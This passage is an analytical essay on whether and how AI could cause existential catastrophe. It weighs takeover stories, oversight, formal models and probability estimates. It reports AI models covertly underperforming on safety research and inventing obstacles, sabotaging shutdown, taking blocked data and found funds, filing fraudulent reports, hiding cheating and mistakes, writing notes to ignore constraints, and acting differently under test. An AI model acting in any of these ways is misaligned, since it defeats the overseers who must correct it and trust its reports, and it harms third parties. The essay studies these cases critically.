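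In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect such a sharp line. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer. They point out that nobody could easily switch Microsoft off like a tool, but Microsoft could not easily take over the world either. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe problems and correct them. The same would be true, they say, of genetically engineered humans, who might eventually be able to defeat everyone else but would first go through many generations of being only somewhat cleverer. They add that OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

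Microsoft is a good example of partial power, and it shows that there is a middle between "before" and "after". It does not show that lessons from the middle will still hold at the end. In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky writes that continuous movement across the gap "does not change the need to generalize" from one side to the other. Arbital gives the example of heat. There is no exact temperature at which things become "super" hot, but a suit that protects a firefighter would be useless inside a star.

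The sceptic can also use that example. Engineers know what a suit can withstand because they heat the material slowly and see it begin to char long before it burns through. Gradual progress is useful if problems can be seen before they become fatal. So the disagreement is more about whether AI's flaws will be visible as it improves than about whether it will improve gradually.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the post while working on alignment at OpenAI, expects that they will. He says there will be a long series of Bobs rather than just one, each more capable than the last and each with a real job. One might be mayor of a town and a later one governor of a province. The final Bob's betrayal would come as a surprise only if all the earlier Bobs had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. If things end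 badly, he thinks people will have had many chances and missed them all.

A proponent can answer that hiding may not require much skill. A system that would lose a fight has a good reason not to start one, whatever its goals, so it may behave well. It might not even plan to hide, just as Bob could be sincerely modest for years and discover what he wants only when he has an army.

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release ten generations of AI before any of them could take over, and each has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one does is 97%, which supports Barak's view. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the flaw is of a kind that stays invisible until a takeover is possible. The chance that developers miss it in all ten generations rises from 3% to 22%. Releasing twenty generations instead of ten lowers that only to 20%, because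 the extra releases help only with flaws that can show up before a takeover is possible.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. Breakthrough Journal explains that OpenAI's agents had learned to cover up their cheating because training rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. They were deceptive long before they could have taken over anything, and people found out, as Barak would expect. But if developers punish only the cheating they detect, they may teach their models to be harder to detect. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI has already given plenty of warning signs and that future ones are unlikely to be clear. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board and decided that the test could continue.

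Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, defines the critical moment as the first at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He accepts that there may be such a moment, but notes that people can learn from smaller failures and sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The first attempt to land people on the moon succeeded, but the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed nearly the whole mission two months earlier, descending to about 15 kilometres above the surface. It is hard to see how anyone could rehearse so closely for an AI system that might take over, because the system would have to believe that it really could. An alternative is to avoid the critical moment by never letting any one system, or any group of systems that might cooperate, become that powerful.

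So there is "only one chance" in the sense that nobody can test how a system behaves when it is able to take over without letting it become able to do so. But people can still learn something beforehand, and how much they learn depends partly on time. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence, thinks that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. The figure is a guess, but more time would certainly help. Microsoft has been in the middle range for decades, whereas AI might pass through it in months if research accelerates enough.

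### If nobody can know

Some people draw a third conclusion from novelty, that nobody can estimate the risk. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody is good at predicting where radical changes such as AI lead, and that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He wrote that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future one could describe. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

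Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people would be very uncertain about what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as to study us, convert us or buy uranium, and conclude that the chance they kill us is 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely and anyone could make the risk look smaller by adding more of them.

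A reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology accepts this even though they put the existential risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000. They use a similar example about aliens to reject the idea that people shouldn't worry about what they cannot know.

Alexander's own rule for complete uncertainty is less convincing. He says that anyone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But the right probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which is his own objection to the list of a hundred. Someone who knows only that a ball is red, blue or green cannot give each colour a 50% chance. The rule would also give "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will make everyone immortal" a 50% chance each, leaving nothing for any other future. Alexander does not apply the rule to AI, where he put the risk of extinction at 33% after long thought, but people who do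 apply it get a frighteningly high probability of extinction from ignorance alone.

Cowen makes a better point about how people reach such numbers. Destruction is easy to imagine and can be described in one word, while a future in which things more or less hold together is complicated. Somebody who spends years thinking through scenarios may therefore become more pessimistic without learning anything. This is a reason to trust the pessimists' figures less, but not a reason to expect a good outcome. Cowen's uncertainty also applies to the benefits of going ahead with AI.

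### "AI is different"

Cowen mistakenly treats ignorance as a sign of safety. *But AI is Different*, an anonymous post from 2026, accuses proponents of the opposite error, using novelty to protect their claim from all evidence. The post gives three examples. If a sceptic says that people have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, the proponent replies that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If the sceptic says that neither humans nor chimpanzees relentlessly pursue a single goal, the proponent replies that a sufficiently intelligent system might. If the sceptic says a shortage of chips will slow self-improvement, the proponent replies that a cleverer system would find a way round it.

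Each reply could be true, but together they make it impossible for the sceptic to win, because the proponent can always imagine a system different enough to escape the comparison. According to the post, this explains why well-informed people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. The post also argues that since historians with access to the archives still disagree about what ended slavery, people should expect to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system from first principles. Barnett and colleagues make the related complaint that the theory is unfalsifiable.

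The charge is fair whenever a proponent treats intelligence as able to solve any problem. But the post's remark about historians would also justify conclusions we should reject. One reader answered that nobody would conclude from the history of electricity or television that AI cannot do all mental work, because it is much clearer how AI could do it. Another commenter, which describes itself as an AI agent called Luci, replied that if confident predictions about unprecedented things are unreliable, so is the confident prediction that AI will behave like the things we already know.

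The example of self-improvement also shows that some of these claims can be tested. The post says that current systems show no self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 found good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and a finding of no effect would have counted against the proponents' case. The claim was testable because it named a process that people could look for.

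To answer the sceptic, people who argue that AI is different have to make that claim specific in the same way. Whether AI can replace the soldiers and workers who might refuse an order is a specific question, because anyone can count how many of them a government still needs.

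## What form a satisfactory answer could take

Sceptics who ask what makes AI different do not all want the same kind of answer, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another. Some want to hear how AI would kill everyone. Others want a mathematical model, a testable theory, an experiment, or a defensible probability.

### A story of how it could happen

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for people who respond to warnings of extinction by asking "But how?" Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Tsimerman a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They sort the ways in which AI might help to kill nearly all humans by who means to kill, and tell one story for each:

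- Nobody does. Robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's workers, customers and voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so farming ends and people starve.
- A state does. Countries hand their borders to fleets of drones that retaliate automatically, and small violations grow into a world war that nobody can call off.
- A company does. Robotics firms that can supply and defend themselves end up fighting governments, and one of them releases deadly germs after preparing a vaccine for its own staff.
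- A few individuals do. They rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works, then carry it out.
- An AI system does. A program that runs a social media feed bribes an employee of another company to hand over a more capable system. The two systems take over the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, and eventually use the surviving people as raw material.

The five categories cover every case by definition, since somebody either intended the deaths or did not. This is useful to a planner, because a defence against rogue AI might do nothing about the other four. But it is no evidence that any of the five will happen, since one could sort hypothetical deaths from a harmless object in the same way. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and present the stories only as possibilities to avoid. Some of the dates in the stories have passed. The company story, for example,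 has AI doing most AI research by 2025, but people were still directing the research at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

The stories work best where they show a familiar safeguard failing. In the first, people starve because nobody needs them as workers, customers or voters any more. In the second, drones have replaced the soldiers who might have refused to fight. The story about individuals is weaker. People trying to kill everyone would also have only one chance, so the story has to assume a simulation accurate enough for an attack nobody has ever tried to succeed the first time.

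*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI system called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that Sable succeeds only because everyone is so careless. Its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI laws, and intelligence agencies that notice Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers.

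When the story opens, Sable can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People used AI to prove it in November 2026, so we can begin to compare the story with the real world. Companies do test their models, and much of the public is alarmed. But OpenAI missed early warnings of the attack on Hugging Face, so some of the carelessness in the story was realistic, although Kraus is right that the story needs a lot of it.

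Adding detail to a story makes it more vivid but less probable. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Suppose there are 40 such stories, at most one of which can come true. The chance that one of them happens is about 24.2%. A sceptic who proves that one story is impossible lowers the total only to about 23.6%.

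The sceptic would do better to look for a step that all the stories share. If every story needs AI systems that hide their goals, and the chance of that is 6% instead of 60%, the total falls from 24% to 2.4%. Kraus suggests that the whole case depends on three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Good evidence on any of these would matter more than adding or refuting another story.

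People often judge detailed stories to be more likely than general claims. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required the same break in relations as well as an invasion.

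### Predicting the result without the moves

Many proponents think it is a mistake to demand any story of how AI would defeat humanity. Almost anyone who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that they will lose, but nobody can predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. Proponents say that we can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how, and that any plan we can imagine is probably worse than the one it would use.

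A result can be easier to predict than the route to it. For example, nobody can predict exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

We have good evidence that Stockfish wins at chess. Chess ratings summarise the results of many games, and a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99%. There is no comparable record for taking over the world. A proponent also has to argue for several things that the rules of chess settle. Chess has exactly two sides, which start with equal forces and try to beat each other, whereas AI systems might not all be on one side or have goals that require our defeat. They also start without an army or any land, and a lack of resources can outweigh skill, since even Stockfish would lose to a good club player if it started with only its king and pawns.

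The chess comparison is still useful if people argue about the size of this handicap. The handicap is large for a system that can only answer questions, and it shrinks whenever people connect AI to bank accounts, factories or weapons. A proponent can point to those connections without predicting the AI's moves, and a sceptic can check whether they exist.

### A formal model

Economists tend to trust an argument more once somebody has turned it into equations. In 2023 Tyler Cowen complained that researchers had published many models of climate change and epidemics, which anybody could criticise and test against data, but that he could not find one for existential risk from AI.

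People who build a model have to state their assumptions, and they can see which ones matter most. Modelling works well for asteroid risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how much rarer larger ones are and extend the pattern to sizes that nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. With AI, the main unknowns are what engineers will invent and how governments will respond, and researchers have no record of smaller extinctions to extrapolate from.

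Mathematicians have made more progress on single steps of the argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of simplified environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. To see why, suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, then in nine cases out of ten it does better by staying on.

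This supports the claim that AI systems with many different goals would resist being switched off. But the theorem is about perfect planners, and we can learn little about real systems by counting goals unless training is equally likely to produce any of them. Developers try hard to produce the one goal in ten that would lead a system to let people switch it off, and we can't infer from the theorem how often they will succeed.

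The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His model requires the probability of catastrophe as an input, so it cannot be used to estimate that probability.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tries to calculate the risk of a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI and gets about 1.6%. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Bates mainly argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step is enormous. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a true chance of 90% or 1%. The four combinations give risks of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%. The average is about 21%, but the risk is below 1% in three of the four combinations.

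This helps explain how two careful people can accept the same assumptions, yet one says that we are probably safe and the other says that the risk is 21%. The average is still the right figure for someone who must decide before finding out which combination is true. Bates's approach also shows which uncertainty would be most worth reducing. But the inputs to all such models are people's guesses, so a sceptic who rejects the guesses has no reason to accept the result.

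### A theory that could turn out to be wrong

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about present AI systems, so that evidence from those systems could show it to be wrong. They do not expect an unfriendly superintelligence to be produced as evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives AI systems alien drives, which mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. Their online supplement lists six kinds of evidence for this. For example, Anthropic's Claude has resorted to blackmail and cheated on programming tasks, several models in an invented scenario chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

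Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, and that Hitler was a person, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, but we would want specific evidence before believing it.

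S.K., a commenter who replied to their post point by point, mentions behaviour that is harder to call human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Versions of Claude seem to share the obsession. Grok became "MechaHitler" after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. S.K. also observes that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing from plotting now.

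S.K.'s best reply is that it would not be reassuring if AI systems had human drives, because aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. A system does not need strange desires to be dangerous, since the worst dictators of the twentieth century had ordinary human desires and a great deal of power.

Sorting bad behaviour into human and alien is a poor test because neither side said in advance what would count as each. Suppose there was a 90% chance that current models would sometimes cheat and blackmail if the alien theory were true, and an 80% chance if the human theory were true. Seeing them do so should then raise the odds of the alien theory over the human one by only an eighth.

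The charge that a theory is unfalsifiable can also apply to its rival. If two theories predict exactly the same events until a superintelligence exists, nothing we see before then can favour either, so "it will be fine" is no easier to test than "it will kill us". Still, if a theory's supporters are very confident, we should expect them to offer some predictions we can check early. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years can also say where to look for it next month. Proponents who became more confident because of what AI has done so far must also accept that different behaviour would have made them less confident.

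The two sides disagree about something testable. Barnett and colleagues argue that people get what they train for, because training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through genes. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks charging interest is wrong, and say the child will predictably think so too.

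The attack on Hugging Face fits this view, though it is not reassuring. OpenAI's training seems to have rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, so the company got behavior it had rewarded but did not want. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about this gap between what training rewards and what developers want. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to close it by finding and fixing faults, and each new generation of models tests that prediction.

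### Experiments and incidents

Many scientists would rather see an experiment than any of these arguments. One of the clearest experiments concerns GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model. Researchers there noticed that Astra did oddly poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused.

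To test whether the subject of the work was responsible, the researchers gave Astra otherwise matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. They scored the results against a hidden list of things a good solution should do. According to Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The gap grew by half when the researchers added an instruction to be careful. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not shown the problem.

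The tasks matched, so Astra cannot have scored worse on safety research just because it is harder. The safety label alone made Astra complete about three-eighths fewer tasks. The experiment does not show why. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, and suggested that the model might treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Zvi is more alarmed, because a misaligned system that sabotages safety research could help produce a misaligned successor.

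Whatever the motive, this is bad news for anyone who hopes AI will do most alignment work. In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring tools did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Other experiments have caught models disobeying more openly. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told OpenAI's model o3 to let itself be shut down, and it sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 runs out of 100. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

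Unplanned incidents are a useful supplement to experiments, which researchers design to provoke particular behaviour. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had tried to block it, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online because it considered the money "effectively abandoned". On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

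Some models also left themselves instructions. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes an unreleased version of Astra that wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. OpenAI found 27 such notes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about concealing its mistakes, including an instruction to be transparent "only if asked".

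The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the Hugging Face attack a significant loss of control, while OpenAI calls it a by-product of models trying to solve a test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Both descriptions can be right, because a company does not have good control of its models if they break into another company while trying to solve a test.

The published cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI decides which ones to publish, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* records its warning that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Finding 27 rebellious notes among a thousand would be much more worrying than finding them among ten million. The first six cases are also a poor guide to the behaviour of finished products, because they arose largely while OpenAI was developing and testing its systems (Martin,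 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*).

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 such tests. A company that runs it on a million similar tasks a day could still see nearly 1,000 failures. Real tasks may also differ from the tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests can miss behaviour that only develops over time, and that future models may learn to hide parts of their reasoning.

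On 3 December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to the news site RBC-Ukraine. This could make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make a model look worse. OpenAI found that models that reason more about how they are being judged heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

Much more has to happen before misalignment causes an existential catastrophe, and there is less evidence for each further step.

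| What a catastrophe from misaligned AI would require | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems act against their makers' wishes | Strong, from experiments and many incidents |
| They conceal it | Good, but mostly to hide mistakes or cheating |
| They pursue aims that outlast the task | Weak; the notes about not being subservient come closest |
| They can defeat people who try to stop them | Little; the agents got into Hugging Face, but its staff removed them |
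| People can never regain control | None |

In most of OpenAI's cases, the model broke a rule to finish its assignment. It took the hospital data for a research task and had no evident use for it afterwards. Breaking rules in this way is a serious fault in a machine with access to other people's computers, but it differs from seeking power over the people who set the task.

Proponents go wrong if they treat evidence for the first two steps as evidence for the last one. The lack of evidence for the last step should not reassure sceptics, because by the time anyone had such evidence, it would be too late to act on it. Counting the harm so far does not solve the problem either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend drawn through the few deaths AI has caused would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current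 technology and not the future systems people worry about.

### Probabilities

Officials who ask how worried they should be are often given a probability of doom, or p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify such a number to a sceptic by citing similar past cases or a reliable theory of how the event would happen. Without either, the forecaster can offer only personal judgement and a record of good forecasts. Superintelligence has no close precedent and no theory like the one used to predict asteroid impacts, so forecasts about it rest on personal judgement.

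Those judgements vary widely. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can decide whom to believe by looking at forecasters' records, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different one. If someone very good at predicting elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we would not take the claim seriously.

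A forecaster's record is also weak evidence of how well they judge rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would say 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, which is ten thousand times too high. But the event would almost certainly not happen, and the forecaster would then lose hardly any points for saying 1% instead of zero. If all true probabilities are equally common, the two forecasters give different answers to only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

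These figures make the task look harder than it needs to be, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which a tournament could manage. But the questions would have to be about things like rare floods or sudden bankruptcies, and we would still not know whether skill at forecasting those carries over to superintelligence.

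Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. Whether or not that is a good rule for politics, leaving out those reasons means that their argument cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

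A number can also give people a false sense that they understand each other. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for that label.

In a new preface to their essay, reissued in October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than in 2024 and still do not come from a validated model or method. That seems right, because although METR's work has improved the evidence on how fast AI is advancing, nobody has a tested way to turn that evidence into a probability of extinction.

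The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have a view of it. A government that does nothing about AI acts as if the risk were too small to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor also take a view when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. They could answer that people can compare two things without measuring either, as when we see that a lorry is heavier than a bicycle. But they would then need to justify the comparison, just as they ask forecasters to justify their numbers.

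The reply does not show that everyone must choose a single figure. Someone may think about the risk and conclude only that it is between 0.01% and 10%, which still rules out near-certain doom and complete safety. That range is more honest than "3%" if they have no reason to prefer 3% to 1%.

Any estimate of the risk from AI, whether a single figure or a range, depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that people do nothing, because the asteroids will come anyway. That assumption doesn't work for AI, because people have to build it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much people will do to make AI safe as well as how capable they will make it. Two forecasters could agree about the technology and still give very different figures because one expects governments to act and the other does not.

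### Conditions that either side could fail

Several of these kinds of answer together could persuade a reasonable doubter if they met some conditions. The same conditions apply to anyone who says things will probably go well.

1. The claim must specify an outcome, a period and what people will do in the meantime. "AI could end badly" does not meet this condition, and neither does "we will adapt".
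2. The argument must identify the steps on which every version of it depends, and give reasons for each. A proponent fails by telling many stories that rely on the same unsupported step. A sceptic fails by refuting one story and ignoring the steps it shares with the others.
3. The evidence must support the step it is meant to support. Cheating in an exam is hardly evidence that AI could defeat an army, and good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour when nobody is watching.
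4. Any probability must come with the reasoning behind it, and with an account of how much it would change if the assumptions did.
5. The theory must predict something about the next few years that the other side does not expect.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, but the experiment on GPT-6 Astra suggests a way to meet it. The two sides could agree to have independent testers give each of the next three leading models matched safety and capabilities tasks, and search for previously unreported kinds of concealed misbehaviour. If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers make AI safer by finding faults and fixing them, the gap between the two kinds of task should close and the testers should find fewer new problems with each model. If the gap closes but the testers keep finding new and better-hidden forms of sabotage, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Each side would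 have to say beforehand how much either result would change its estimate.

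## What sceptics owe in return

Some sceptics would say that they have no estimate for such a test to change, only doubts about the proponents' case. That position is consistent, and it only requires them to explain their doubts. People who call the risk negligible do have an estimate. If "negligible" means less than 1 in 1,000, they are more than 99.9% sure that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe. Finding gaps in the proponents' argument is not enough to justify that much confidence.

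### Unconvinced or confident

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, thinks Jacob Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but he finds Coxon's account of the AI companies plausible and disconcerting. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his reaction to Coxon's resignation.

Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford, tells Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he can't rule out extinction by AI but ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow. He calls it a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. Science fiction may well explain why many people believe in the danger, but that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Kaplan also needs to defend the comparison with aliens, because companies are spending billions to develop AI and none is doing the same to bring aliens here.

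Other critics refuse to discuss probabilities at all. An article in Prospect argues that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger is about who gets to frame the debate, not about numbers. A critic can fairly decline to give a number, though the article's title does predict that we are all going to die, "but not from AI".

### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to come through. They start from an argument with two premises:

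1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems govern while people run their private lives, although humanity would have lost control in that case too. The period is a few thousand years.

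If humanity survives, at least one of the argument's two premises is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail, and find a difficulty with all four.

In the technical plateau story, the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But AI keeps improving, with enormous amounts of money and talent behind it, and might start to improve itself. It may not need to exceed human intelligence, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous through numbers alone. Critics reply that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that the data will run out. Those obstacles might delay powerful AI by decades, but this story requires a delay of millennia.

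In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans the research, perhaps by restricting the special chips it requires. Governments would first have to agree that the danger is real, then give up the profits and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, but the larger accidents that would persuade more people are less likely to happen. People would also have to blame the AI and believe that no minor adjustment could have prevented the accident. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that is, because OpenAI responded with faster alerts and automatic pauses, the sort of adjustments that make a ban look unnecessary.

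In the alignment scenario, powerful systems exist but have no wish to destroy us. Indifference would be enough, but an indifferent system would still compete with people for energy and materials and might resist their control. Indifferent systems may also be unprofitable. If a system cared only about exploring space and left the Earth without hurting anyone, its makers would have nothing to sell, so they would build another one that stayed. Cappelen and colleagues add that companies will train AI workers to serve one firm against others, which will bring the AI into conflict with people. This is their weakest point, because human employees also serve one firm against others without trying to destroy humanity.

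In the oversight scenario, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every method of doing this depends on something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a switch that might jam. Even a 0.1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 95% chance over 3,000 years. Better AI might improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect dangerous periods whenever a new ability arrives before the defence against it. They also think developers would respond to any extra margin of safety by building more powerful systems.

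The arithmetic about oversight is correct, but it assumes that the annual risk never falls. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the total risk over 3,000 years would be about 18%. That is still alarming, but much of the pessimism about oversight comes from assuming a constant risk, not from anything known about AI.

Anyone who relies on one of these stories also has to accept what it requires. Someone who expects oversight to save us should want it funded. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people who hope for a ban should think about how to make use of accidents as well as how to prevent them. They imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system kills everyone. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let every accident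 happen, because an accident would certainly do harm and might not lead to a ban.

### From stories to odds

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that each story fails if the ones before it have failed, and multiply these chances together. They repeat the calculation with the estimates that several imaginary people might give.

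| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

On the alignment fan's estimates, the science proves too hard in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, which leaves 900 at risk. A ban saves humanity in a fifth of those, leaving 720. Alignment works in half of the rest, leaving 360, and oversight saves humanity in 40% of these. Humanity is destroyed in the remaining 216 futures.

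Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will happen. To keep the risk below 5%, they must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau happened. To keep it below 1 in 1,000, they must be more than 99.5% sure. This is the most useful part of the calculation, because it shows sceptics how confident they need to be and about which claims.

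The individual figures are difficult guesses, though. The alignment fan's 40% is the chance that oversight works *after alignment has failed*. If alignment failed because AI systems had learned to fake good behaviour, they could probably fool the people monitoring them too. Lowering that figure to 10% raises the risk from 21.6% to 32.4%. In the model, every future outside the four stories is also a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues treat some odd cases, such as hostile AI systems that keep one another in check forever, as special kinds of oversight, and they accept that one could add a fifth story. A fifth story with a 50% chance of working if the other four failed would halve the alignment fan's original risk to 10.8%.

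The biggest problem is that when people are unsure, how worried they are depends on whether they first see the four stories or the three steps in Katja Grace's version of the argument for catastrophe. Somebody who has no idea whether alignment will work may cautiously give it a 20% chance. If they give each of the four stories 20%, the risk comes out at 41%. If they give each of Grace's three steps 20%, it comes out at 0.8%.

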